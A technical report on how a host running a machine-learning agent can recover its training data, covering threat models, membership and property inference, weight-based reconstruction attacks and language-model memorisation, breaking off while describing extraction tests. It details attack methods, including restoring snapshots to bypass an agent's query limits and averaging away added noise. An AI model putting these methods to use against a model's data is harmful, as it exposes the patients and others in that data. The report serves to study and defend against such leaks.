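# How a machine-learning agent on an untrusted host leaks its training data, and what encryption, secure enclaves and differential privacy prevent

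## The agent, its host and what the host can observe

A machine-learning agent consists of a trained model and the program around it, which together take inputs from their surroundings and act on them. One agent might read a patient's complaint and book an appointment, while another might control a robot's arm. Training adjusts the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine what it computes, until the model does well on a collection of examples. Traces of those examples remain in the weights and show in the agent's behaviour, so someone with enough access to either can sometimes recover training data.

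The *originator* trained or owns the agent and wants to keep its training data private. The *host* controls the machine the agent runs on. When a company serves a chatbot from its own data centre, it is both originator and host, and outsiders see only the chatbot's answers. When the two differ, the agent's weights are on a machine that another party controls. Even an honest host can be called untrusted, which means only that the privacy of the training data should not depend on the host's promises, its staff or its ability to keep intruders out.

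### Why agents run on other people's machines

Some customers will not, or legally cannot, send their data to an AI company, so the company sends its model to them. *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (Sambi, 2026) describes two ways in which Google installs its Gemini models and agents on a customer's premises. One version runs on hardware that Google supplies and has no outside connection ("air-gapped"). The other runs on the customer's own hardware, while Google manages the software. The buyers are governments and firms under strict rules about where their data may go. *Google adds AI & partner tools to air-gapped cloud* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.5 Flash was generally available in the air-gapped version by October 2026. Google says that it cannot shut that version down remotely, according to DataCentreNews UK. This reassures the customer, but it also means that Google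 has little control over its agent after delivery.

Phones and robots are hosts too. Google has trained models on phone users' private data and deployed them on Android for tasks such as next-word prediction (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, 2026). The makers of the SwiftKey keyboard also trained language models on what users typed. According to *Privacy-Preserving Transformers* (2025), privacy rules at first confined them to data from 2018 or earlier, and they later used differential privacy to train on newer typing. A next-word predictor is barely an agent, but it creates the same exposure, because each phone's owner holds a model trained partly on other people's sentences. Google DeepMind built a model to run on the robot itself because many robots must work without network delay or without any connection. The model card, *Gemini Robotics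 On-Device 2* (2026), lists images, text, and robot sensor and action data as training material, and limits distribution to "trusted testers".

In the third common case, the agent runs on a rented cloud machine. The chip maker NVIDIA reported in April 2026 that OpenAI runs some of its most demanding workloads, including ChatGPT, on Google Cloud, so OpenAI's host is also one of its main competitors.

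Running a model locally keeps the host's data private but makes the originator's data less private, because the model is sent to the host. Vendors often present local running as a gain for privacy. Kotwani and Mullen (2026), in *Introducing Support for Local AI Models in the Antigravity SDK*, list privacy as an advantage alongside lower cost and offline use, because the user's code and requests never leave the user's machine.

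### The malicious host

Computer scientists faced this problem before agents used machine learning. In the 1990s they built *mobile agents*, programs that could pause on one computer, move to another with their code and current state, and resume there. In *Security for Mobile Agents* (1996), Farmer, Guttman and Swarup described an agent that visits the servers of two competing airlines to find a customer the best flight. The second airline can raise the fares that the agent recorded at the first. The first can change the number of seats the agent will request from two to 100, so that false bookings fill its cheaper rival's flight.

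Farmer and colleagues listed secrecy among several goals they considered impossible. They argued that encrypting a program achieves little because a host has to read the program to run it, and that if an agent carries a key or a credit card number in usable form, "someone will peek." Cryptographers soon disputed the claim that a host must be able to read whatever it runs, since a machine can carry out some computations on encrypted material. The practical advice, though, was to keep secrets out of the agent. Farmer and colleagues expected the travel agent to make a reservation and the customer to pay separately, so that the agent never needed the card number.

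That advice does not work for a trained agent. The training data influences weights throughout the model, and the agent cannot function without them, so a programmer cannot simply leave the secret out.

### Three kinds of access

In this threat model, the originator trains the agent in private, without any influence from the host. The host then receives the agent, runs it for as long as it likes, and tries to learn about the training data. It may have substantial computing power and outside knowledge, such as its own files on some of the people in the data. The host may also want to copy the model for its commercial value or tamper with its decisions, but those are separate harms that matter here only where they help expose the data.

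A host with *white-box access* can read the weights and every intermediate value. The operator of an ordinary machine has this access. Jansen and Karygiannis (1999), in *Mobile Agent Security*, a guide from the US standards institute NIST, wrote that a platform can monitor every instruction an agent executes, along with its unencrypted data. NIST withdrew the guide long ago, but the point also applies to neural networks. Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026), in *When Agents Handle Secrets*, note that a cloud provider who controls the hypervisor, the layer of software beneath the customers' virtual machines, can read a model's unencrypted weights whatever protections the application has. The host can also calculate how the model's error on any chosen record would change with each weight, which several attacks use.

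*Query access* means that the host can choose inputs and see outputs but cannot read the weights. How much this reveals depends on the output. Joud, Moëllic and colleagues (2021) observe in *A Review of Confidentiality Threats Against Embedded Neural Network Models* that a model may return only a label or the probability of every possible label. The host learns less from "urgent" than from "urgent, 0.97", because an unusually confident answer can be a sign that the model was trained on that case.

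A *side channel* is information that a running computation gives off, such as its timing, memory traffic or power use. Joud and colleagues describe an experiment that recovered images of handwritten digits from a chip's power consumption while a neural network running on it processed them. Those images were the network's inputs, not its training data. More often, researchers use side channels to work out a model's architecture and weights. An attacker who recovers these goes from query access to something close to white-box access, which allows stronger attacks on the training data.

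Hosts that physically possess a machine can have different kinds of access to the model on it. Joud and colleagues consider query access plus side channels the more realistic assumption for a model locked inside a small device, even when the attacker is holding the device. A server's administrator normally starts with full access, but special hardware can restrict it. NVIDIA states that its confidential-computing feature keeps the prompts and fine-tuning data of Gemini models encrypted even against the operators of the infrastructure.

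### Copying, pausing and rerunning

A stored agent is a set of files, and a running agent is those files plus the contents of some memory. The host controls both. It can save the whole memory to disk as a snapshot, stop the agent between two instructions, start many copies from the same snapshot, or return any copy to an earlier state. The agent cannot reliably detect this. Farmer and colleagues explained that nobody else can tell the copies apart either, because an agent carries no secret key of its own, so a clone's code and signed data match the original exactly.

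Safeguards inside the agent's own program therefore give little protection. If the program refuses to answer after 1,000 queries, or locks itself when the questions look like an attack, the host can restore the snapshot from before the first query and continue. Adding random noise to the answers is no more effective. If the agent adds fresh noise with standard deviation σ to each risk score, the host can rerun the same query *k* times from the same snapshot and average the results. This reduces the standard deviation of the noise to σ/√*k*, which is a tenth of σ after 100 reruns. A host that also supplies the machine's random numbers already knows the noise and can subtract it without averaging.

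Daly and colleagues faced the same danger in the servers that train models for Gboard, Google's keyboard. They give the example of a program that trains for 1,000 rounds and releases a model every ten, with noise added to protect users. If it crashes in round 206, it can resume only from a state saved at the end of rounds 200 to 205. Repeating an earlier stretch could release a second model for the same round with different noise, and the two together would reveal more about the users' data than either alone. To prevent this, Google keeps the record of past releases in a separate cluster of protected machines, where the operator of the training run cannot roll it back. An agent alone on a host's server has no such outside record. But rerunning the agent does not average away noise that the originator added during training, because every copy of the weights contains the same noise.

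### Four kinds of leak

Suppose a hospital trains a triage agent on its past emergency visits. Each record holds the patient's age and sex, vital signs, the nurse's note, sometimes a photograph of an injury or a rash, and the urgency that the staff assigned. An insurer wants to use the agent on its members' advice line but will not send their medical complaints to the hospital, so the agent runs on the insurer's server. The training data is *D* = {*z*₁, …, *zₙ*}, where each *zᵢ* is the record of one visit. The insurer could try to learn four things about *D*.

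The host could recover an exact training record *zᵢ*. If the agent writes text, the right opening words might lead it to continue with a real nurse's note from the training data, including the name and date. Researchers call this *extraction* when a generative model outputs the passage, and *reconstruction* when the attacker calculates the record from the weights.

Or it could obtain a likeness, a record *z′* close to some real *zᵢ*, such as a blurred version of a patient's photograph or a visit with the right diagnosis and an age that is off by two years. Joud and colleagues describe a related attack in which the attacker already knows a person's harmless details and uses the model's output to infer a sensitive one. Likenesses are harder to judge than exact copies because they can arise by chance. Feverish toddlers, for example, are common in emergency rooms, so an invented record of one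 will resemble some real patient's. A likeness is evidence of a leak only to the extent that it is closer to the real record than the best guess the insurer could have made without the agent.

In *membership inference*, the insurer already has a record *z*, perhaps from a member's claim, and wants to know only whether *z* is in *D*. Even this yes-or-no answer can be very damaging. If the hospital trained the agent only on patients with a particular disease, finding that a person was in the data discloses that the person has the disease, as Joud and colleagues point out for models of this kind.

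Finally, the insurer might want a fact about the dataset as a whole, some quantity *f*(*D*), which it could try to learn through *property inference*. *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?* (2025) gives the demographics of a hospital's patients, and the fraction of them with HIV, as facts that a set of doctor-patient chats may contain and that the hospital may want to keep confidential. An insurer could use such a figure when it negotiates prices. According to *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks* (2026), researchers first showed the attack on simple statistical models, then on neural networks, and more recently on language models. Property inference also covers what one might call the *structure* behind the data. If the hospital had also let the agent practise in a simulation of its emergency department, the agent's behaviour could reveal how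 many beds the simulation had and who got one first.

A defence against the first three kinds may not work against the last. A method that hides every individual patient can still reveal the share of patients with HIV, because adding or removing one patient's record hardly changes that share.

### Training data and run-time data

The insurer's server also holds information unrelated to training. Forough and colleagues divide an agent's memory into the text it is currently working on, a searchable store of documents, records of past sessions, and the weights and any later additions to them. Only the weights carry training data. The rest is *run-time data*: the prompt with the agent's instructions, the documents it retrieves and its notes from earlier conversations.

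A white-box host can read the data an agent consults at run time without any clever attack. If the hospital ships a folder of a hundred model cases for the triage agent to consult, the insurer can open the folder. Precautions during training, however strict, don't protect these cases, because they were never used in training. Much of the run-time data will belong to the host anyway. For example, according to Lagonsin, the search tool in Google's air-gapped product answers questions from the customer's own text, audio and video, and keeps both the index and the conversations inside the customer's perimeter.

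Reports of leaks from AI agents often concern run-time data. Forough and colleagues cite LeftoverLocals, a flaw that let one user of a shared graphics processor reconstruct another user's entire conversation from data left in the processor's memory. The breach was serious, but it revealed nothing about the model's training data. Run-time data can, however, become training data. What a person types on a phone is run-time data for the keyboard, and it becomes training data once the developer uses it to train the next model. Similarly, if the hospital retrieved the insurer's logs and retrained the triage agent on them, the members' complaints would become training data.

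### Three defences

Originators have three main technical ways to protect the training data of an agent that must run elsewhere. Homomorphic encryption lets the host compute with the agent's weights while they stay encrypted. A secure enclave is a hardware-isolated area of the host's machine whose contents the operator is not meant to read. Before the originator sends the weights, the enclave can prove which code is running inside it. Differential privacy is applied during training and limits how much any single record can change the probability of any resulting model, so even a host that has the weights can learn little about one patient.

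## Reconstructing training examples from the weights

Training computes a model's weights from its training records, so a host with white-box access can try to work backwards from the weights to the records. Researchers have recovered training images this way from small networks trained on up to a few hundred images. They disagree about how far the method extends and whether the host can tell a real record from a false one.

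### How a record enters the weights

Write each training record as an input *xᵢ*, a list of *d* numbers, with a label *yᵢ*. A neuron in the network's first layer multiplies each of the *d* numbers by a weight and adds up the products. Gradient descent, the usual training method, repeatedly nudges every weight in the direction that reduces the model's error. For one record *x* and one first-layer neuron with weights *w*, the nudge is

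Δ*w* = −η *e* *x*

where η is the step size and the number *e* measures how the error on that record changes with the neuron's output. The nudge is the record itself, multiplied by a single number. If the hospital trained its triage agent for one step on one patient, the insurer could subtract the old weights from the new ones and read off the patient's record, up to scale.

Real training takes many steps over many records, so the total change in a neuron's weights is a weighted sum of all the records. This holds only if training does not also shrink the weights at each step, a common practice called weight decay. *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees* (Tansley, Makhlouf and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact to identify, from the first layer alone, the directions in the input space that the training data occupied. Each neuron holds a different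 mixture of the same records, and the host must separate them to recover any one record. Inspecting the neurons' weights directly is rarely enough to do this. *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks* (Haim, Yehudai and colleagues, 2022) reports an inspection of all 1,000 first-layer neurons of networks trained on images, which found at most three or four that resembled a training image.

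### Model inversion and class averages

An older attack, *model inversion*, uses the model's output instead of the mixtures. The attacker starts from random noise and adjusts it to maximize the model's confidence in a label, such as "urgent". The result is an input that the model strongly associates with that label, which need not resemble any one patient. *SoK* (2025), a review of reconstruction attacks, reports that some researchers think model inversion recovers only one representative sample per class.

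Haim and colleagues tried model inversion on their own networks. With 20 training points on a circle, it found seven, all where the model's output was at a maximum or minimum. With images of digits, animals and vehicles, it produced noisy or blurry class representatives. How much such an average reveals depends on what the class covers. In a face-recognition model, each class may be one person, so the average is a portrait of that person, whereas an average of the thousands of patients in the class "urgent" identifies none of them.

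### Working back from the margin

Haim and colleagues showed how to recover individual training examples from a network's weights. Their network Φ(θ; *x*) has weights θ and sorts inputs into two classes, labelled +1 and −1. Its output is positive for the first class and negative for the second, so *yᵢ*Φ(θ; *xᵢ*) is positive when the network classifies record *i* correctly, and larger when the correct output is further from zero. Training minimises the logistic loss, the sum over all records of log(1 + exp(−*yᵢ*Φ(θ; *xᵢ*))). This loss never reaches zero. Even after the network classifies every record correctly, larger weights reduce the loss further, so the weights keep growing while their direction settles.

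Earlier theorists had worked out where the direction settles for *homogeneous* networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a factor *a* multiplies the output by a fixed power of *a*. Most networks built from ReLU neurons (which output zero whenever their sum is negative) qualify if they have no skip connections and no bias terms after the first layer. In the limit of very small training steps, and once the loss has become low enough, the direction converges to a stationary point of this problem:

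minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to *yᵢ*Φ(θ; *xᵢ*) ≥ 1 for every *i*

In words, the network tends towards the smallest weights that keep every record at least a distance of 1 on the correct side, which amounts to the widest possible margin between the classes. At a stationary point there are numbers λᵢ ≥ 0 such that

θ = Σᵢ λᵢ *yᵢ* ∇Φ(θ; *xᵢ*)

and λᵢ = 0 unless *yᵢ*Φ(θ; *xᵢ*) = 1. The gradient ∇Φ(θ; *xᵢ*) lists how the output on record *i* would change with each weight. The final weights are therefore a weighted sum of gradients, one for each training record that lies exactly on the margin.

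Records away from the margin have λᵢ = 0, so they drop out of the equation and the attack cannot recover them. This happens because, under the logistic loss, a record's influence on training shrinks exponentially as the network classifies it more confidently. A record whose score is higher by 10 changes the weights about 22,000 times less, so late in training almost all the change comes from the hardest cases. For a triage agent, these would be borderline patients, such as the man with chest pain whom the nurse nearly sent home. Obvious cardiac arrests would leave little for this attack to recover.

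The host knows θ and can compute the gradient for any input it invents. It does not know the records, the λᵢ or even *n*, the number of records. Haim and colleagues therefore start with *m* ≥ 2*n* random candidates, assign half of them to each class, and adjust the candidates and their λᵢ together to minimise

‖θ − Σᵢ λᵢ *yᵢ* ∇Φ(θ; *xᵢ*)‖²

plus a penalty for negative λᵢ and another for pixel values outside the valid range. Surplus candidates do no harm, because they can end up with λᵢ = 0 or as duplicates of others.

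Haim and colleagues gave the first demonstration in 2022. They trained networks to classify 500 small images, either handwritten digits as odd or even, or photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection as animals or vehicles. Each network had one input per pixel value, two layers of 1,000 neurons and one output. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, so the network for these photographs has 3,072 inputs and about 4.07 million weights. The 500 photographs contain 1.54 million numbers. The host therefore has more equations than unknowns, which makes reconstruction more plausible but doesn't guarantee it.

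They ran the attack 100 times with 1,000 candidates each and compared the results with the real images by *structural similarity* (SSIM), a score based on local brightness, contrast and pattern that equals 1 for identical images. The attack recovered dozens of training images, a little noisy but recognisable. A later paper reports a count of about 50 of the 500 for CIFAR-10. The good matches, with SSIM above 0.4, were images on the margin, as the theory predicts.

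Haim and colleagues tested the attack under favourable conditions. They trained for a million passes over the data and started the first layer from unusually small weights, which improved the reconstructions. Larger training sets made the attack harder, and convolutional networks, the usual choice for images, resisted it. The attack did work on a network with bias terms in every hidden layer, which the theorem does not cover. Haim and colleagues said they could not fully explain why the attack worked, since nothing guaranteed that the equation had only one solution.

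### How many weights it takes to store a dataset

In *A Law of Data Reconstruction for Random Features (and Beyond)*, Iurada, Bombari and colleagues (2026) ask how large a model must be before its weights determine the whole training set. They distinguish two kinds of memorisation, fitting the labels and storing the inputs. Fitting *n* labels means satisfying *n* equations, which generally takes at least *n* adjustable weights. Storing the inputs as well means holding *dn* more numbers, *d* for each input. They find that a model can memorise the labels once its number of parameters *p* exceeds *n*, and that whole inputs can be reconstructed once *p* is well above *dn*.

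They prove their results for a simplified network, the random features model:

*f*(*x*) = φ(*Vx*)ᵀθ

Here *V* is a fixed table of random numbers with *p* rows, φ is a nonlinear function applied to each entry of *Vx*, and training adjusts only the *p* weights in θ. The vector φ(*Vx*) holds the *features* of *x*. If θ starts at zero, gradient descent on the squared error makes θ a weighted sum of the training records' features, much as in the margin equation. The attack searches for *n* inputs whose features can be combined to give θ. With the squared error, every record can contribute to θ, wherever it lies relative to a margin.

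In the worked example, the training set was 50 photographs of frogs and 50 of trucks from CIFAR-10, so *n* = 100, *d* = 3,072 and *dn* = 307,200. The training error fell to zero once the number of weights, *p*, passed 100, but the reconstruction error stayed high until *p* was on the order of 307,200. At *p* = 10*dn*, or 3,072,000 weights, the attack recovered all 100 photographs, almost indistinguishable by eye from the originals. With ReLU features, some runs returned photographic negatives, because these features do not determine the sign of the input.

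The theorems assume that the records are independent draws from a well-behaved distribution, scaled to the same length √*d*, that their number *n* grows no faster than *d*, and that *p* grows faster than *dn* log² *d*. Under these assumptions, Iurada and colleagues prove that if an attacker finds *n* inputs whose features span those of all the training records, each input must lie close to a real record. They rule out two inputs lying close to the same record, which would leave another record unrecovered, only for *n* = 2.

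A host also has less information than the theorem assumes. It sees only θ, a single combination of the training features, rather than the whole space that they span. The evidence that θ is enough in practice is experimental. Tansley and colleagues later proved that the same attack works from θ alone, provided that the attacker finds the exact minimum and that φ is bounded and smooth, which excludes ReLU. However, their guarantee requires a number of weights that grows at least as fast as *dn*⁴. For 100 records that is a million times *dn*, so the proof establishes that recovery is possible but does not confirm where the threshold lies.

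The pattern extends beyond random features. Iurada and colleagues recovered 100 CIFAR-10 images from a fully trained two-layer network with 4*dn* weights in its last layer. They saw a similar transition in residual networks, a deep design common in image recognition, trained on only ten images. In these experiments the attacker also needed the last layer's weights from before training, because the final weights are those initial weights plus the changes learned from the data.

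Many real models are below the threshold. For a network with 11 million weights trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, *dn* is 153.6 million. Iurada and colleagues suspect that recovering an entire dataset is impossible when *p* is far below *dn*, because *p* weights of fixed precision hold on the order of *p* bits and the dataset needs on the order of *dn*. This would not protect every individual. They point to evidence that models especially memorise unusual records, and to earlier work in which an attacker who knew every record but one could recover the last from certain simple models. An insurer with files on many of the hospital's patients has some of the knowledge this attack requires. The same earlier work showed that differential privacy limits such reconstruction.

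Reconstructing records with only a few fields takes far fewer weights than reconstructing photographs. If the hospital coded each visit as 200 numbers and trained on 100,000 visits, *dn* would be 20 million, a small number of weights for a modern model. But *n* would be 500 times *d*, well outside the range the theorems cover. Iurada and colleagues expect the law to hold there too, but have not proved it.

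### Many datasets, one set of weights

*No Prior, No Leakage* (Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues, 2025) answers the question that Haim and colleagues left open. It shows that the margin equation can have infinitely many solutions, most of them false, which is unfavourable to the attacker.

Their argument starts from how ReLU neurons work. On a given input, each neuron is either active or outputs zero. As long as two inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂ activate exactly the same neurons in a two-layer network, the gradient ∇Φ changes between them along a straight line. If they also share a label, then

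λ₁∇Φ(θ; *x*₁) + λ₂∇Φ(θ; *x*₂) = (λ₁ + λ₂)∇Φ(θ; *x̄*), where *x̄* = (λ₁*x*₁ + λ₂*x*₂)/(λ₁ + λ₂)

The attacker can replace the two records with their weighted average, and the equation still holds exactly. For example, two urgent patients aged 30 and 50, with equal λ, merge into a 40-year-old with their average pulse and temperature, a record that matches nobody who ever visited the hospital.

Splitting reverses this by replacing one record *x* with two false ones, *x* + α*v* and *x* − β*v*. This works for any direction *v* and any positive α and β that leave the same neurons active and the label unchanged. The attacker divides the original λ between the two records so that their weighted average is *x*.

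Splitting can produce false training sets much further from the real one than merging can. Suppose one corner pixel is black, with value 0, in every training image. At an exact solution of the margin equation, the first-layer weights are sums of training inputs, so the weights on that pixel are also zero and the network ignores it. The attacker can then split an image into one copy with +1,000 in the corner and another with −1,000, and the equation still holds. Refael and colleagues prove for two-layer networks that if the training inputs leave any direction of the input space unused, there are false training sets arbitrarily far from the real one whose points all lie exactly on the margin. Five hundred images in 3,072 dimensions always leave such directions unused. When the training inputs barely use a direction, the false records can still move along it, but only by a limited distance.

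A host has *prior knowledge* of the training data, such as that a pixel value of −1,000 is impossible. Haim and colleagues had used such knowledge when they started from candidates of about the right scale and penalised impossible pixel values. Refael and colleagues tested the attack without it. They trained a network on 500 random points on a sphere of radius 1 in 784 dimensions, then started the attack from spheres of other radii. The attack satisfied the equation about equally well each time, with final losses between 330 and 332, but the reconstructions were further from the real data when the assumed radius was further from the true one. In another test, they added a constant to every pixel of the CIFAR-10 training images without telling the attacker. After a shift of 0.5, the reconstructions kept only vague features of a few images, and after a shift of 5, the attack failed entirely.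 The outputs looked like averages of several training images, which is what merging would produce.

Refael and colleagues suggest that an originator could defend itself by training on data with a secret shift. This looks like weak protection against a host, which has to feed the agent its inputs and so knows their format and range. The host can also read any program that applies the shift. The originator could hide the shift inside the first layer's bias terms, but that would only add *d* unknowns to the host's search. Refael and colleagues concede that their defences do not provably prevent reconstruction, since an attacker might infer the range of the data from the model.

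### Whether the two results conflict

Iurada and colleagues seem to find that the weights determine the training data, while Refael and colleagues seem to find that they do not. Both findings can be right because the two papers analyse different models and assume the attacker has different information.

In the random features model, the first layer is random and never trained, so it responds to every direction of the input space, including those the data leave unused. Moving a candidate along an unused direction therefore changes its features, which the attack detects. The corner-pixel trick works only because training has removed the network's sensitivity to that pixel. Merging is also difficult, because two different images will almost never activate exactly the same neurons out of millions of random ones. Iurada and colleagues also assume the attacker knows the length of every input vector.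 This prior knowledge alone rules out splitting a record along a direction at right angles to it, because both halves would be too long.

Data confined to a few directions therefore has opposite effects in the two settings. Tansley and colleagues prove that, for random features, such data lowers the number of weights the attacker needs. In experiments with 100 records occupying 30 of 60 dimensions, an attack that first identified those dimensions succeeded with about half the network width. In the setting Refael and colleagues study, the same property makes the false solutions unlimited.

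Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Reconstruction*, come closest to settling the matter because they study whether the margin equation itself has a unique solution. They replace ReLU with a power function, *t*ᵅ. When α = 1, the network is linear and its weights reveal only one weighted sum of all the records. When α = 2, they reveal only a table of products between input fields, weighted and summed over the records. When α is 3 or more, the weights can determine each record on the margin exactly if the records are independent and the network is wide and varied enough.

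For α = 3, that last condition requires at least *d*(*d* + 1)/2 neurons, which is 4.7 million for CIFAR-10 images. It also requires the records on the margin to span the entire input space, because each neuron's weights are a sum of those records. This rules out the case in which Refael and colleagues find unlimited false solutions, so the theorems are consistent. Haim and colleagues' experiment with 500 images met neither requirement, so their reconstructions probably relied heavily on prior knowledge.

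Haim and colleagues found that longer training improved their reconstructions, while Refael and colleagues argue that it makes networks less susceptible, because false solutions can move further from the real training data as the network approaches the margin solution. The difference may again come from the attacker's prior knowledge. Longer training makes the equation hold more exactly, which helps an attacker who can rule out absurd candidates but gives other attackers more ways to go wrong. An originator would be unwise to assume that the host lacks this knowledge. An insurer, for example, knows that ages run from 0 to about 110 and what a plausible pulse is, and can see from its own claims files how such values go together.

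### Simulating the training run

The margin equation describes where an idealised training run ends. *Simulating Training Dynamics to Reconstruct Training Data from Deep Neural Networks* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack that tries to reproduce the run itself. The attacker has the weights from before and after training, θ₀ and θ_f. It starts with dummy images of random noise, trains a copy of the network on them from θ₀, and compares the resulting change in the weights with the true change, θ_f − θ₀. It then adjusts the dummy images to align the two changes more closely, and repeats the whole process until the match stops improving. The loss also includes a term that favours smooth images, which is another piece of prior knowledge.

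Many developers start from a published model and fine-tune it on their own data. If the hospital did so, the insurer could download the θ₀ that the attack requires. The attacker does not need the exact training settings. Tian and colleagues assumed a batch size, tried a range of learning rates, and kept the one whose simulation matched best after a few dozen steps. The results were about as good as with the true settings.

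They tested the method on ResNet-18, a standard residual network, fine-tuned on small sets of CIFAR-10 images. They ran all the computation on one consumer graphics card.

| Training images | Average SSIM | Time (hours) | Memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.314 | 1.1 | 4.3 |
| 50 | 0.198 | 6.1 | 10.5 |
| 80 | 0.217 | 12.8 | 15.7 |
| 120 | 0.120 | 15.4 | 22.3 |

An earlier method, which treats all of training as one large step, scored 0.077 on 50 images and 0.048 on 120. Tian and colleagues judge that they recovered nearly all the images well in the sets of 20 and 50, and about 80 in the set of 120. The averages are low by the 0.4 standard that Haim and colleagues used for a good match, although SSIM can give a low score to an image with the right subject and the wrong background. Memory limits the attack in practice, because the attacker has to store the entire simulated run to trace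 how each dummy image affected the result.

The method also recovered ten larger photographs from a vision transformer and short sentences from a small language model trained to classify them. It recovered some sentences word for word. Others had the right words in the wrong order, so that "andy promised that we would go" became "we promised that andy would go". In a nurse's note, an error like that could swap the patient with the relative who brought her in.

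*TLDR*, short for "Training-Like Data Reconstruction" (Suhail, Gupta and Sethi, 2026), assumes much less. The attacker has only the finished classifier, without its starting weights, any gradients from training or a collection of similar images. The paper reports reconstructions highly similar to the training data, as measured by SSIM, from several types of network trained on much larger datasets than earlier attacks of this kind could handle.

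An earlier version, *Network Inversion for Training-Like Data Reconstruction* (Suhail and Sethi, 2024), explains the method and applies it to four standard image collections, including CIFAR-10. A second network, the generator, learns to produce images that the classifier assigns to a chosen class. Extra terms in its loss keep the images varied, which stops it from producing one average image per class. Three further cues steer it towards the training data. On training images, a classifier should be more confident than on arbitrary ones, its outputs should change less under small disturbances, and its loss should have a smaller gradient with respect to the weights, because training has already reduced that loss. The generator also favours smooth images with valid pixel values.

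These cues are good at separating training images from noise but much worse at separating them from other real images, since a classifier that generalises well is also confident and stable on photographs outside its training set. An image that satisfies all three may therefore be "training-like", meaning typical of the training data, without being part of it. This is more likely with the networks in the 2024 version, because Suhail and Sethi chose models with too few weights to memorise their data and trained them with measures against memorisation.

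### Likenesses that match no real record

A reconstruction can resemble the training data without resembling any one record in it. Model inversion can produce an average over a class, and merging can produce an average of a few records. In *On the Reconstruction of Training Data from Group Invariant Networks*, Elbaz, Yehudai and colleagues (2024) report that if a network is designed to give the same answer for a photograph and its mirror image, the margin attack tends to return a blend of the two. If the network also ignores rotations, the blend can contain up to eight versions. When they added an assumption about what natural images look like, the reconstructions of digits improved considerably.

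An attack can also produce plausible images that were not in the training data. Refael and colleagues cite experiments by Runkel and colleagues in which the outcome depended heavily on the attack's random starting point, and some starting points led to such images.

Researchers typically pair each reconstruction with the nearest real record and report the distance or the SSIM, but these scores can't distinguish a leak from a chance resemblance. A fairer test would also measure the distance to real records from the same hospital that the model never saw. If a reconstruction is no closer to the training records than to these, it reveals what the hospital's patients are like in general, but not who was in the training data. The distinction hardly matters for a detailed photograph, such as one of a particular frog against a particular leaf, because a reconstruction is very unlikely to match it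 by chance.

The host has a harder problem, because it has no real records to compare with. Haim and colleagues picked out their best results by matching 100,000 candidates against the true training images. But the attack's output can help the host tell which candidates are real. In the experiment with 20 points on a circle, discarding near-duplicates and candidates with small λᵢ left a clean reconstruction. Tian and colleagues gave their attack 60 dummy images for a network trained on 40. The 40 that matched real images had contributed between 1.12 and 1.95 to the change in the weights, measured by the size of their total gradient, and the other 20 between 0.22 and 0.84. A host could have separated the two groups without seeing any training images. With only 20 dummy images for the same 40 training images, the attack merged several originals into one, but the poor final match between simulated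 and real weights revealed the problem.

These checks identify surplus candidates but would not expose a merged record, which satisfies the margin equation as well as the originals do. A host that wanted more certainty could rerun the attack from many random starting points and see which records recur, or run a membership test on each candidate. An insurer may not bother to do either. If it raises a member's premium because a reconstructed record looks like hers, she pays more whether or not she ever visited the hospital.

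## Training text that language models repeat

Most current agents use language models, which learn to predict the next *token* (a word or part of a word) from the text before it. A large language model has far more training data than weights, so *p* is well below *dn*, the threshold at which the weights could determine the whole dataset. Yet some language models can reproduce an entire novel, which a host can obtain by running the model.

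### How much a model can hold

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured the capacity of small language models by training them on random sequences. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, or 11 bits per token, so it carried 704 bits, and no sequence helped to predict another. A model that gives a sequence probability *P* can encode it in −log₂ *P* bits. If that takes fewer than 704 bits, the saving must come from information about that sequence in the weights. As the researchers added sequences, the total saving rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Doubling the numerical precision of the weights raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight.

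At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with 8 billion weights can store 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues give the example of a recent model of that size trained on 15 trillion tokens. Its capacity averages about 0.002 bits per training token, or 0.1 bits per 50-token passage. This is a large extrapolation, since the models in the random-sequence experiment had at most 20 million weights, but even if the true capacity were ten times higher, it would average only about one bit per passage.

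The average is a poor guide to how much the model stores of any particular passage. Suppose storing a novel takes 3 bits per token beyond what general knowledge of English supplies. A novel of 100,000 tokens then needs 300,000 bits, about a hundred-thousandth of the model's capacity. The model could store thousands of novels word for word and almost nothing specific about the rest of its training data.

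Repetition strongly influences which passages a model stores, because every copy pushes the weights in the same direction. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested Phi 4, whose developer did not train it on whole copyrighted books. From one copyrighted book, Phi 4 could reproduce only famous quotations that many websites repeat, including verses from the King James Bible. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, found that models had memorised more text from books that had more reader ratings on Goodreads, with a rank correlation of 0.70.

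A fact that appears on few pages is seldom repeated in training, so mostly larger models retain it. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) put 1,400 questions of increasing obscurity to 93 open-weight models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion weights. The share of correct answers rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of weights. But text that looks unlike its surroundings, such as a card number in an email, is hard to predict, so it changes the weights more each time it appears. In *Gradient-Free Privacy Leakage in Federated Language Models through Selective Weight Tampering*, Rashid, Dasu and colleagues (2026) found this effect when fine-tuning GPT-2. Ordinary sentences changed all its layers about equally, while phone numbers, passwords and prescriptions caused large changes concentrated in the last few. In the hospital's data, the most exposed text is therefore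 likely to be both unusual and frequent, such as the uncommon name of a patient who came in 40 times.

### Measuring extraction

The standard test takes 100 tokens of known training text, gives the model the first 50 (the *prefix*), and checks whether it continues with the other 50 exactly. A language model writes one token at a time, so the probability of the exact continuation is a product:

*p* = P(*z*₅₁ | *z*₁…*z*₅₀) × P(*z*₅₂ | *z*₁…*z*₅₁) × … × P(*z*₁₀₀ | *z*₁…*z*₉₉)

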